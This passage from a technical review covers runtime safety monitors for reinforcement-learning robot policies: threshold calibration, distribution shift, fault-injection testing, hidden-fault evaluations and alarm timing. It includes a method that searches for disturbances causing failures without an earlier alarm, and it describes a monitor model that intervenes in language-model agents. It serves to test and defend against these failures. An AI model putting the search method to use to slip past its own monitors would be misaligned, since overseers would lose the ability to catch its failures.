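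The delays in the benchmark are not directly comparable, because most of the other detectors used a percentile threshold and may have raised more false alarms. CUSUM was the fastest detector on the engine-dependent fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its speed probably came from a lower threshold. A fair comparison of delays requires setting each detector's threshold to give the same false alarm rate per episode.

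### Set the threshold with labelled anomalies?

The conformal guarantee covers false alarms alone. As Römer and colleagues note, a similar guarantee for failures would require failure data.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) generated such data in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* by simulating a rudder manoeuvre in aircraft whose exact handling was uncertain. They collected 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached an unsafe 0.5 g, and applied the conformal rule to them. This limits the share of unsafe runs that get no alarm at least 0.25 seconds before the violation. The average miss rate in their tests stayed below the target, but the limit applies only to this one failure, in aircraft that vary as the simulated ones did.

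Other builders use labels to balance both kinds of error. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to reach for a door handle. Their monitor scores each camera image by its distance to the nearest stored image from normal runs. To set the threshold, they labelled 692 images, 20% of which showed an anomaly such as a hand in front of the camera, and chose the value with the highest F1.

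On 467 further images, the monitor detected 82.3% of the anomalies, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. That works out to 79 of 96 anomalous images detected and false alarms on 28 of 371 normal ones, or about 7.5%. The monitor checks up to 15 images a second, so false alarms would often interrupt normal runs. Santhanam and colleagues observed unnecessary recoveries, particularly when movement blurred the picture.

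Choosing a threshold this way assumes that future anomalies will score about as high as the labelled ones. The test images contained the same kinds of anomaly as the labelled set, so the test couldn't show whether other kinds would also score that high. In one run, the gripper hit the door handle but the score stayed below the threshold.

F1 also depends on how common anomalies are. If they made up far less than 20% of the images, normal images would count for more in the total and the best threshold would usually be higher. Santhanam and colleagues say in a footnote that normal data alone would be enough to set the threshold, and that the anomalies only constrain it further.

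For unforeseen events, it is safer to set the threshold by its false alarm rate on normal runs and use labelled anomalies to compare scores and window lengths. The labelled anomalies may all be obvious, and a threshold raised to suit them could miss a subtler event that a lower threshold would have detected at an acceptable false alarm rate.

### When normal operation changes

Exchangeability can fail without any fault in the system. Retraining the policy changes the states it visits, and therefore the scores, even if the new policy is better. Low winter sun changes camera images, and a worn joint needs more force for the same movement.

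A small shift in scores can change the false alarm rate severalfold. Suppose the highest score in each normal episode follows a bell curve, and the threshold is set so that 1% of these episodes trigger a false alarm. If wear raises every score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%. An increase of a full standard deviation raises it to 9.2%. A change that lowers the scores is harder to notice because the only symptom is fewer alarms.

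Xu and colleagues measured this on real robots. In one test, a towel started crumpled instead of flat, beside an unfamiliar blue spatula. In another, the robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With the band set from normal conditions, most of the scores flagged most of the successful runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were slow and jerky enough to count as failures. Even if they are right, an operator would still face an alarm in most runs that finished the task.

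Builders can check for this problem by holding back the most recent weeks of recordings, or all the recordings from one robot, and testing on those. A test set drawn at random from the same recordings as the calibration set wouldn't reveal it, because both sets share the same conditions. If the false alarm rate on the held-back recordings is clearly above the target, conditions vary more than they do in the calibration set.

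The most direct fix is to recalibrate the monitor, as Xu and colleagues did with successful runs from each new setting. Someone has to recognise that the setting has changed, decide that the new one is acceptable, and collect enough new runs before relying on the monitor.

Another repair raises the threshold in advance to allow for a limited change. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, summarise a version that uses an f-divergence, a type of measure of how much two distributions differ. Total variation distance is one example, and it makes the calculation easy. If the distribution of highest scores moves by at most d, then

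new false alarm rate ≤ old false alarm rate + d

To keep the false alarm rate within 1% when d is at most 0.005, the builders calibrate for 0.5%, which takes at least 199 episodes. If d could be 0.01 or more, calibrating for any rate above zero would put the bound above 1%.

They need to know d before the change happens, and they can't get it from past normal runs. Beirami and Islam tested a related safeguard on a simulated F-16 in which a reinforcement-learning policy controlled the throttle. In their harshest conditions, the aircraft met its speed requirement in 19 of 20 runs with the safeguard and 12 of 20 without it. However, they made the enlargement optional and gave no limit on the change in those conditions, so the results are encouraging but don't demonstrate the guarantee.

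Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need a limit on the change. It adjusts the threshold after every result. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the rule, which for a monitor would be

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + γ(a − eₖ)

Here a is the target rate, aₖ the working rate that sets the threshold for episode k, and γ the size of the adjustment. The error eₖ is 1 if a normal episode raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, a false alarm lowers the working rate from 1% to 0.505%, which raises the threshold. It then takes 99 normal episodes without an alarm to return to 1%. Over enough episodes, the average false alarm rate approaches 1% however conditions change.

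The guarantee does not cover any particular episode or week. Three false alarms in a row would push the working rate below zero, and the rule would then accept every score. The monitor would raise no alarms for nearly 100 episodes, whatever happened in them. A smaller γ makes this less likely but also slows the response to a real change.

Wu and colleagues object that the standard rule reacts equally to harmless and disastrous errors, so they make the correction larger when an error causes more harm. In their application, an error makes the controller more cautious. Builders can't simply use the same fix in a monitor calibrated on false alarms, because there each error makes the alarm less sensitive.

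The rule also requires knowing whether each alarm was false. If the fallback stops the arm, nobody sees how the episode would have ended, and someone may have to inspect the robot to find out whether conditions were normal. If a joint begins to fail and the operators, finding nothing obvious, record every alarm as false, the threshold will rise until the monitor treats the failing joint as normal.

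## Test the monitor on stand-in disturbances

Once builders have set the threshold, they know roughly how often the monitor will raise a false alarm, but not how often it will detect a disturbance. To measure that, they have to invent disturbances and test the monitor on them. Haider and colleagues invented five for the robot arm: a box twenty times heavier, a box twice as large in each dimension, a sphere in place of the box, a box that started near the edge of the table, and a box that slid sideways at 25 centimetres a second.

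Each of these five disturbances became a known unknown as soon as Haider and colleagues defined it. They consider the test reasonable anyway, because training included none of the five and nobody can test on an event that is truly unknown. This is a fair defence for the policy and the monitor, since neither had data from the disturbances. The monitor's designers do know about them, though, and much of good test design is keeping that knowledge out of the monitor.

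### What a test on named faults can show

Such a test measures the detection rate for one fault, at one size, in one simulator. A poor result is often more informative than a good one, because a monitor that misses the heavy box has a blind spot its builders can work on. Detecting the box shows only that the monitor can catch that fault, and perhaps other changes that affect the arm in a similar way.

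A monitor's average score depends on which disturbances the testers chose, so it doesn't estimate how well the monitor will detect unforeseen events. PEDM, an ensemble that predicts the next state, had an average AUROC of 0.90 over five disturbances. It reached about 0.98 on the big box, the sphere and the moving box, but only about 0.78 on the heavy box and the box near the edge. If Haider and colleagues had tested only the three easier disturbances, they would have reported about 0.98 for the same monitor.

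The average would estimate future performance if the five were a random sample of the disturbances the arm will meet, but nobody has a list of those disturbances to sample from. Test designers tend to pick faults that are easy to imagine and simulate, and these may well be easier to detect too.

Suppose a share w of future disturbances will be of kinds that the builders tested. Then

overall detection rate = w × (rate on tested kinds) + (1 − w) × (rate on untested kinds)

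If w is 60% and the monitor detects 90% of the tested kinds, the overall rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Nobody knows w either, so builders should report the detection rate for each fault separately and use an average only to compare detectors on the same test.

### Fix the monitor before running the first fault

The builders should freeze the policy, the monitor and the threshold before they run any fault, and write down which comparisons they will make. Mittag and colleagues named three comparisons in advance in their study of ACTI, the score inspired by reversed physical processes. One compared ACTI with its forward-only version, and the result went against their original idea.

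The faults should enter through every channel the monitor is supposed to cover: sensors, actuators, dynamics and timing. They should also start at different moments, because a motor that sticks while the robot arm reaches for the box may look very different from one that sticks during the grasp. In OOD-RL-Bench, every fault began at step 166 of 500, so the results don't show how well the detectors would find the same fault earlier or later in the flight.

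Each fault should be tested at several sizes to find the smallest that the monitor detects acceptably. Mittag and colleagues tried five sizes of error in the simulated lander's movements, from 15% to 120% too large, and PEDM's AUROC rose with each increase, from 0.61 to 0.93. The practical difference is larger than it looks from AUROC alone, because a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the disturbed steps would also have flagged about 70% of normal steps at the smallest size and 17% at the largest.

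Testers also have to decide what counts as one observation. Twenty disturbed episodes with 334 steps each after the start of the fault give 6,680 scores, but they all come from one policy and one fitted monitor, and another policy trained in the same way might fly differently. In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment from different random seeds and kept all ten, regardless of performance. They fitted the detectors afresh for each policy and treated each policy as one observation when they calculated the uncertainty.

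This is the right way to test a claim about a method. A builder who will deploy a single frozen policy can test the monitor on that policy's episodes alone, but has to repeat the test after any retraining.

### Live faults and edited recordings

A tester can inject a fault live, while the policy is running, or edit the recording of a normal run afterwards. Editing takes little effort, and it gives every detector exactly the same run with the same fault. But it doesn't work for actuator and dynamics faults, because the recording doesn't contain how the system would have moved or how the policy would have reacted.

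Suppose the lander's engine jams on. In a live test, the policy commands the engine off as the lander rises, but the engine keeps firing and the lander climbs into states it never visits in normal operation. If the tester instead edits a normal recording so that every engine entry reads "on", the states still describe an ordinary descent. A model that checks movements against actions would detect the mismatch, while a density score would stay in its normal range. The live test in OOD-RL-Bench gave the opposite ranking for a stuck engine, with a density score as the best detector.

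Mittag and colleagues injected their four actuator and dynamics faults live and edited recordings for the other five, which affect the readings. They regard editing as faithful whenever a change to the recorded readings can represent the fault. That is true only if the policy doesn't use the faulty readings, for example because the fault is in the link between the sensors and the monitor. A policy that reads the same broken sensor will act on the wrong values, which will change the system's true path. In the main comparison of the ACTI study, three of the four faults were edited into recordings, so the comparison mostly left out the policy's reaction.

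Live injection is only as realistic as the simulator. Multiplying all the lander's movements by a constant stands in for a change in its mass or engine power, but a heavier lander wouldn't move in exactly that way.

### How knowledge of the test leaks into the monitor

The most obvious leak comes from tuning. If builders try several window lengths on the test faults and report the best result, that figure will probably be too high.

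Choosing between finished detectors has the same effect. Suppose fifteen detectors would each detect 70% of disturbed episodes in the long run, and a builder tests each one on 20 episodes. If their results are independent, the best of the fifteen will detect about 87% on average, by luck alone. Real detectors tend to succeed and fail on the same episodes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. Testing the chosen detector on fresh episodes corrects this error, but if those episodes contain the same faults, they can't show whether the choice also suits other faults.

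Information can also leak into the test through the choice of fault size. A tester who sees the results before choosing a size could truthfully report that PEDM is either poor or excellent at detecting the lander's oversized movements, depending on the size chosen. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because it is easy to dismiss a fault that no detector finds as too weak to include.

### Set severities without looking at any detector

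In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing severities from the faults' effects on the data alone. For each of the 54 pairings of nine faults with six environments, they ran one pilot policy from twenty starting points at a range of severities. They measured how much the fault changed the recording, for example how far the readings moved from those of a matching normal run. They then picked five severities that produced about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could have, and ran no detector until these were fixed.

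Only 39 of the 54 pairs qualified. Mittag and colleagues excluded a pair if the effect clearly shrank as severity rose, if they couldn't find five distinct levels, or if the simulator became numerically unstable. If a fault depended on a particular action, they also required that action to occur in 20% to 80% of normal steps.

Delayed readings were excluded in four environments because a longer delay could have a smaller effect. This is probably because the movement repeats. If a robot's stride takes ten time steps, readings that arrive ten time steps late nearly match the current ones.

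The procedure removes one bias but may introduce another, because it often excluded the faults that are hardest to detect. Delayed readings and action-dependent dynamics, the hardest in the original benchmark, each dropped out in four of the six environments. An average over the remaining faults is probably higher than an average over all nine would have been. Mittag and colleagues also lowered their planned minimum from six faults to four after seeing how few qualified, but before running any detector. They published the reason for every exclusion.

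The levels can be compared only within one fault, because the middle level of sensor noise may be much more or less serious than the middle level of a stuck motor.

### Compare each run with a normal run at the same steps

A monitor can also seem to detect a fault when its scores are only drifting, as many scores do during a normal episode. Prediction errors, for example, often grow towards the end or when the system touches something. If a test starts a fault partway through an episode and checks whether the later scores are higher than the earlier ones, they might have been higher without the fault.

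Mittag and colleagues avoid this by pairing each disturbed run with a normal one:

1. Run the frozen policy without a fault from a chosen random seed, and compute the score at every step.
2. Run it again from the same seed, with a fault that starts at step 166. For a sensor fault, edit a copy of the normal recording instead.
3. Discard the scores from before step 166 in both runs.
4. Calculate the AUROC between the remaining disturbed scores and the remaining normal scores.
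5. Repeat with other seeds and average the results.

Both sets of scores cover the same steps, so normal drift affects them equally. Suppose the score in a normal run always equals the step number, and a fault has no effect on it. The before-and-after comparison would give an AUROC of 1, and the matched comparison would give 0.5.

When Mittag and colleagues compared each detector's scores on disturbed runs with its scores on normal runs at the same steps, the average AUROC of the OOD-RL-Bench detector that looks for diverging paths fell from 0.90 to 0.54. PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

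A tester can measure the drift by taking normal episodes, labelling every step after step 166 as disturbed, and calculating the AUROC. Without drift, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. The path-divergence detector got 0.81. Kernel density got 0.38 because its scores tended to fall during a normal episode, so a before-and-after comparison could make it look worse than it is. In the ACTI study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, appeared to detect faults in normal runs when tested this way.

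The choice of test can change the conclusion. In a pilot by Mittag and colleagues, which used one policy and a before-and-after comparison, including the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies and matched runs, the gain was 0.01.

Matching has its own limits. The two runs diverge after a live fault, so the comparison includes all the fault's later consequences. Matching can also understate how well a detector could perform. Suppose normal scores rise evenly from 2 to 4 over the steps being compared, and a fault adds 0.5 to each. The disturbed score is higher than the normal one at every step, but the AUROC is only about 0.72 because it also compares early disturbed steps with late normal ones. A threshold that rose with the normal scores could separate the two better.

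The labels need similar care. Haider and colleagues labelled every step of a heavy-box episode as disturbed, including those before the gripper touched the box. If 40% of the steps labelled as disturbed (an invented figure) came before contact and had ordinary scores, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.8.

Testers should also check the fault-injection software. A fault of size zero should reproduce the normal run exactly, as it did for Mittag and colleagues. If it doesn't, the detector may be responding to a side effect of the software.

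### Hold back a whole family of faults

Mittag and colleagues warn that later designers could fit their detectors to the published faults, and recommend testing on whole families of faults that the designers held out, such as all sensor faults or all dynamics faults. Holding out only a few sizes of the same fault is a much weaker test, because the designers already know what that fault looks like.

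In OOD-RL-Bench, the window-statistics detector caught sensor noise, sensor dropout and mixed-up readings almost perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 0.68 on late readings and the three dynamics faults. A builder who compared detectors only on the first three disturbances would have chosen it.

Builders can hold out each family of disturbances in turn, choose the score and window length without it, and then test the monitor on it. This shows whether their way of making these choices works for a kind of fault they left out. However, builders who know they will test on a dynamics family may include a prediction-error score because of it, and every family still comes from a list the same people made.

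### Let outsiders choose the faults

In a stricter design, people who didn't build the monitor choose the faults. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019) announced a programme of this kind, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Some teams wrote software that generated new situations, and others built agents that had to detect and adapt to them. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists the categories the teams agreed on, which include new objects, actions, rules and goals, each at an easy, medium or hard level.

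*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes one of the tests, which used the board game Monopoly. An agent played a series of games against three fixed opponents, and from some point onwards every game contained the same kind of change. The evaluators could add more dice, or give Boardwalk its own colour so that its owner could build there without buying any other property. Other changes, such as a biased die, were visible only in the statistics.

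The builders did not know what the change would be or which game it would first appear in. The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 changes. They published a separate set for practice and occasionally released a few of the hidden changes to help the builders improve.

The secrecy later applied to the evaluators too. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports that they received no information about the agent's design, so they couldn't pick changes to suit or defeat it.

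In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report how their agent performed in an independent evaluation. Each trial consisted of 100 games, and a detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change.

| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40% | 47% | 48% |
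| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Changed layout or colour groups | 52% | 32% | 32% |

This agent was the best in the evaluation on most measures. It kept track of the expected rents, dice rolls and similar attributes, which probably explains why it detected changed attributes much more often than other changes. The nine figures average 56%, but the average would have been 85% if the evaluators had changed only attributes, and 39% if they had changed only the layout.

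The difficulty levels predicted detection poorly, since the agent detected hard new classes slightly more often than easy ones. They may have been better at predicting how much a new class hurt performance, as the agent won 76% of its games before any change, 71% after an easy new class and 29% after a hard one.

In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), another team reports that its system detected 73.8% of the hidden changes in its evaluation, with no false alarms. The evaluators kept the missed changes secret so that the team couldn't adjust the system to them. The system's win rate didn't always fall when it missed a change, so some of the misses may have been harmless.

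A hidden test measures performance on faults that the builders neither chose nor saw, which removes most of the leaks described above. But evaluators still had to think of the faults and program them into Monopoly, and secrecy doesn't make those faults resemble the surprises of real operation. Kejriwal and Thomas also acknowledge relying on the builders' good faith not to exploit accidental clues in the software. Two of the first three teams they evaluated didn't use reinforcement learning, so SAIL-ON is better evidence about how to run a hidden test than about how well monitors work on frozen policies.

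The robot arm's builders could organise a small version. They would give an outside team the simulator and a list of the sensors, but not the monitor's design, and hand over the frozen monitor only after the team had written its faults. The team would mix in some normal episodes and report the results by fault family. Withholding the details of missed faults would protect the next test, but the builders of a real robot need to know about dangerous ones. The team should disclose those and write new faults to replace them.

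### Search for failures automatically

A program can also look for faults, by searching through combinations of small disturbances for one that makes the policy fail. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning for this search. A second agent picks a disturbance at every step, such as a push on the gripper. It gains reward if the arm drops the box and loses reward for improbable pushes, so it learns to look for the most probable route to a failure:

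maximise log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the episode ends in failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, and p is its probability density under a model the tester supplies. The formula treats the disturbances as independent.

Suppose pushes follow a standard normal distribution, and over five steps the box falls after either one push of size 5 or five pushes of size 1. The five small pushes are about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable, so the search favours them. A human tester might not think of them, and a monitor that checks one step at a time is more likely to miss them than the single large push. To test the monitor as well as the policy, the tester can reward the search only for failures that occur without an earlier alarm.

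*Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, cites work on other kinds of search. Fuzzing changes test inputs at random and keeps the promising ones for further changes. Other methods look for a varied set of failures, because a search that aims only at failure may find the same one repeatedly.

Systematically varying a task can also produce failures for testing a monitor. *OGAM* (2026) describes an experiment with four robot policies that follow written instructions. All four completed ten tasks under the original wording. Each then received 130 rewordings, with the scene and the starting position unchanged. Success fell to 48% for the weakest policy and 92% for the strongest. Depending on the policy, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of the failed runs and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. The 100% figure is for the strongest policy, which failed only 11 times. Because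 only the wording changed, the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would handle a broken camera.

A search can prove that a blind spot exists, but it usually can't prove that there are none, because it explores only the disturbances its designers allow and stops when the computing budget runs out. For example, a search that can push the gripper but can't change the weight of the box will never test the monitor on the heavy box. The share of runs that end in failure also can't be read as the system's failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures.

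Once builders change the monitor to catch a failure the search found, that failure no longer counts as an independent test. So they should search early, while they can still change the design, and save the outsiders' hidden faults for the version they intend to deploy.

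## Check that the alarm comes before the harm

A monitor can detect every disturbance in a test and still prevent no harm, because its alarms may come too late for the fallback to work. In their experiment with the robot arm, Haider and colleagues judged the same monitors in three ways, and the monitors looked much worse when an alarm counted only if it came in time to prevent an accident.

### Five disturbances and 198 dangerous drops

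Haider's team ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes with each of the five disturbances they had invented. They recorded an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres up.

| Disturbance | Box delivered | Dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box twenty times heavier | 82 | 30 |
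| Sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Sliding box | 44 | 68 |

They fitted three monitors on 100 normal episodes. The nearest-neighbour monitor measured the distance from the current state to the closest recorded one. The sequence monitor used a network with memory to predict the next few states from earlier ones. PEDM, the ensemble described earlier, predicted the next state from the current state and action. Each monitor's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores in separate normal runs.

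### High AUROC, late alarms

In their first evaluation, Haider and colleagues followed the usual machine-learning practice of labelling every step of a disturbed episode as positive and every step of a normal episode as negative. The average AUROC was 0.90 for both the nearest-neighbour monitor and PEDM and 0.89 for the sequence monitor, which gave little reason to prefer one over another.

This measure ignores when the alarm comes. A high score after the box has hit the floor improves the AUROC as much as a high score before it. The second evaluation therefore used the buffer time, the number of steps between the alarm and the harm:

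buffer time = step of the dangerous drop − step of the first alarm

If the alarm comes at step 20 and the box drops at step 32, the buffer time is 12 steps. An alarm after the drop counted as no detection.

With the sphere, the nearest-neighbour and sequence monitors had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but they often raised the alarm only after the drop. This is probably because a sphere rolling away produces very unusual readings, which are easy to detect but come too late to be useful. When the box started near the edge of the table, the nearest-neighbour monitor warned much earlier than the other two because the starting position was itself unusual.

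Buffer time can also mislead, because the earliest alarms score highest, even when they are accidental. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, it has an 18% chance of raising at least one within 20 steps. A later drop would then seem to have come with plenty of warning.

### Replay each accident with the arm stopped

A buffer of 12 steps is enough only if the fallback needs 12 steps or fewer. To find out how many it needed, Haider and colleagues replayed the dangerous episodes in the simulator. The simulation was deterministic, so the same starting conditions and actions always led to the same drop. For each episode, they did the following:

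1. Replay the episode with the policy in control until one step before the drop.
2. Switch to the fallback, which leaves the motors still, and see whether the box drops dangerously anyway.
3. If it does, start again and switch one step earlier.
4. Stop at the first switch that prevents the drop, or when there are no earlier steps to try.

Stopping the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 dangerous drops. Of the other 47, 41 involved the sliding box, which presumably kept sliding when the arm stopped.

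An alarm now counted as a detection only if it came before the last step at which the fallback would have worked. PEDM did best, with an average detection rate of 0.65 and an average false positive rate of 0.81. The sequence monitor's rates were 0.55 and 0.84, and the nearest-neighbour monitor's were 0.52 and 0.85.

PEDM's false positive rate of 0.81 is almost certainly the share of harmless disturbed episodes in which it raised an alarm. If so, the rate does not measure how often PEDM would interrupt normal work, and it is compatible with a threshold that only 1% of normal steps exceed. The study defines false positives only by saying that the calculation works "in the opposite way" to the one for detections, but the published rates all match whole numbers of disturbed episodes without a dangerous drop. If the false positives came from normal episodes, a monitor would also have the same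 rate for every disturbance, whereas PEDM's rate ranged from 0.52 with the box near the edge to 1.00 with the sliding box.

The detection rates need similar care. They match whole numbers of episodes only as shares of all 198 dangerous episodes, including the 47 that the fallback couldn't have prevented. With the sliding box, even a perfect monitor would have scored no more than 27/68, or 0.40. Converting PEDM's rates back into episodes gives a clearer picture:

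| Disturbance | Dangerous drops | Preventable by stopping | Average buffer needed | PEDM alarms in time | Harmless episodes with a PEDM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 steps | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 steps | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.3 steps | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Near the edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 steps | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Sliding box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 steps | 20 | 32 of 32 |
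| Total | 198 | 151 | | 122 | 227 of 302 |

PEDM was therefore in time for 122 of the 151 preventable drops, or 81%, which is considerably better than one would expect from the 0.65. It did worst with the heavy box, where it was in time for only 13 of 30 drops. The weight doesn't affect the readings until the gripper lifts the box, and the arm had to stop an average of about 19 steps before the drop. The nearest-neighbour and sequence monitors were in time for three and four of these drops respectively, about as many as a monitor would catch in a dozen steps if it had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step.

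### Why the evaluations disagree

The main reason is that the AUROC compares disturbed steps with normal ones, while the replay test compares dangerous disturbed episodes with harmless disturbed ones. A perfect detector of disturbances would have an AUROC of 1 but a false positive rate of 100% in the replay test, because it would raise the alarm in every disturbed episode. Haider and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is very sensitive but not very specific.

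Some of the alarms in harmless episodes were arguably justified, because an operator might also want an alarm when the policy fails at its task. The policy delivered the large box in only 14 episodes, so at least 34 of the 48 episodes without a dangerous drop were still failures.

The replay test also gives the monitor more time to raise a false alarm than a correct one, because an alarm at any step of a harmless episode counts as false, while an alarm in a dangerous episode has to come before the deadline. Episode length can strongly affect a monitor's measured performance. In *RESCUE*, a study of monitors for robots that follow written instructions, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found that simply counting the steps separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000, because every failure lasted until the 220-step time limit. When they restricted another monitor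 to the early part of each episode, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

One remedy is to compare all episodes over the same observation window. *EgoOddball* (2026) takes this idea from survival statistics, where researchers compare only the patients still at risk at a given time. For the robot arm, a tester could count alarms in the first 20 steps of every episode that has reached step 20 without a drop. A monitor can still legitimately use elapsed time in operation, but a test should show what the monitor adds beyond elapsed time alone.

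### The deadline depends on the fallback

Whichever monitor is running, the number of preventable accidents depends on both the fallback and the state of the robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The policy failed in 66 of 481 simulated episodes with changed conditions. The researchers saved the complete state every eight steps, so they could return to any saved point and try several continuations with small random errors added to the movements. They called a point recoverable if their cautious estimate of the chance of finishing the task from there was at least 50%.

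When the policy simply continued, only 14 of the 66 failures contained a recoverable point. The researchers then tried a short scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, put down and released anything it was holding, and backed away before the policy resumed. This raised the number to 33. But the same script made things worse for a deliberately weakened version of the policy, reducing the number from 50 to 43 out of 51.

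An alarm that comes too late for one fallback may therefore be early enough for another. An alarm can also come too early. In 8 of 20 failures that they examined more closely, the script's chance of success didn't simply decline over time, so it could be less likely to work at an earlier moment than at a later one. This matters for the replay of the robot arm, which found the last step at which stopping worked and gave credit for any earlier alarm. Stopping earlier may usually be safer, but testers should check by running the fallback from the moment the alarm went off.

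Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (*PREFAIL*, 2026) searched for the last useful stop on a physical robot as well as in simulation. The robot arm carried an object on a flat tray at full speed, and a run failed if the object fell off. They repeated each failed run with an emergency stop halfway through. If the stop prevented the fall, they tried a later one, and if it didn't, they tried an earlier one, halving the remaining interval each time. For a fall at step 100, this takes about seven repetitions instead of up to 100, but it assumes that every stop before the last useful one would also have worked.

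They also counted late alarms differently. Haider and colleagues treated a late alarm as a miss, while Shangguan and colleagues treated it as a false positive. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in time for 60 of 100 failures, late for 30 and not at all for 10. Its detection rate is 60% by the first method and 60/70, or 86%, by the second. Readers can't compare published detection rates without knowing which method the researchers used.

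Some fallbacks are themselves dangerous. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that a drone that lands whenever its camera software becomes unreliable may come down in a tree or on a road. Their controller changes the drone's normal route as little as possible while ensuring that it can always reach a safe landing place within a fixed number of steps, without the camera. This gives the fallback a better chance of working however late the alarm comes, but makes the route more cautious. Calibrating the alarm still requires some examples of the changed conditions, which leaves a gap for unforeseen events.

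Hodge and colleagues describe a more flexible system, FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to help work out a fallback during operation. It accepts a new fallback as safe if it stays away from known failure states. This check doesn't cover unforeseen kinds of failure, so the fallback can have the same blind spot as the policy.

### A hopping robot that fell before any alarm

No monitor can give more warning than the time between the start of a disturbance and the harm. In Hong's study of sensor drift, the drift in the velocity readings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, grew by 0.05 at every step. Hopper fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and none of the monitors had raised an alarm. The monitors typically needed about 50 steps of drifting data to detect the drift. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness" and found it to a lesser extent in a two-legged walker,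 but not in two more stable robots.

The Hopper policy fell in about half of the episodes even when there was almost no drift, so nobody would have deployed it. Still, the drift probably caused most of the falls in the first 25 steps after it began. If the policy's ordinary falls were spread evenly over the 700 steps that followed the start of the drift, only about 2% of episodes would have ended that early. But the experiment can't show how common early falls would be with a policy that hops reliably.

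Hong concludes that no internal monitor could detect such drift in time. The experiments don't support such a broad claim, because all the monitors used one-step prediction errors. After 25 steps the velocity readings were off by a total of 1.25, and comparing them with the changes in position might have revealed the error earlier. Much larger drifts also triggered the existing monitors before the robot fell.

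Hong recommends that other agents or a supervisory system monitor fragile robots externally. But an outside observer would have the same 25 steps and would use some of them to communicate. If the fallback needs 30 steps, no monitor can trigger it in time, and the builders have to make the policy more robust or the robot harder to knock over.

### A correct alarm can still make things worse

An early alarm is only useful if it prevents more harm than it causes by interrupting good runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a fallback that stops the robot, resets it and restarts the task. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful episode.

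About 137 of every 1,000 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT would fail. A monitor that stopped each of these immediately would save 220 steps per episode, worth about 0.23, for a total of about 31. Each false alarm loses about 1.24, because it requires a reset and another attempt. The savings would therefore offset only 25 false alarms among the 863 successful episodes, a rate of 2.9%. Across both policies and a range of assumptions about when false alarms occur, this break-even rate was between 2.0% and 3.3%.

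That limit applies to a perfect failure detector. A real monitor, which measured how long the robot had gone without moving much, detected 88% of the failures, but not until step 133 on average. Its false alarm rate was 7.25%, above its limit of 1.0%, so never intervening would have been better.

These limits are so low because all the failures were timeouts that did no damage, so stopping early saved only time. If each failure had also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate stop always prevented it, the same calculation would raise the limit from 2.9% to about 14%. A builder worried about injuries can therefore accept many more unnecessary stops than one worried about lost time.

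The same problem affects AI agents built on language models. In Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, a second model predicted whether an agent was about to fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it did, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, one agent succeeded in 64% of tasks without these interventions and at most 38.5% with them. The change in the success rate is

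failure rate × share of failures rescued − success rate × share of successes spoiled

where both rates come from runs without interventions. In a trial on simulated household tasks, another agent failed 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes, which gives a gain of 0.107 − 0.062, or about 4.5 percentage points. They helped only because there were so few successes to spoil. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 tasks, with and without interventions, before switching them on. That may be too few for a robot whose dangerous failures are rare, but the comparison is the right one.

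### Should a monitor detect novelty or predict harm?

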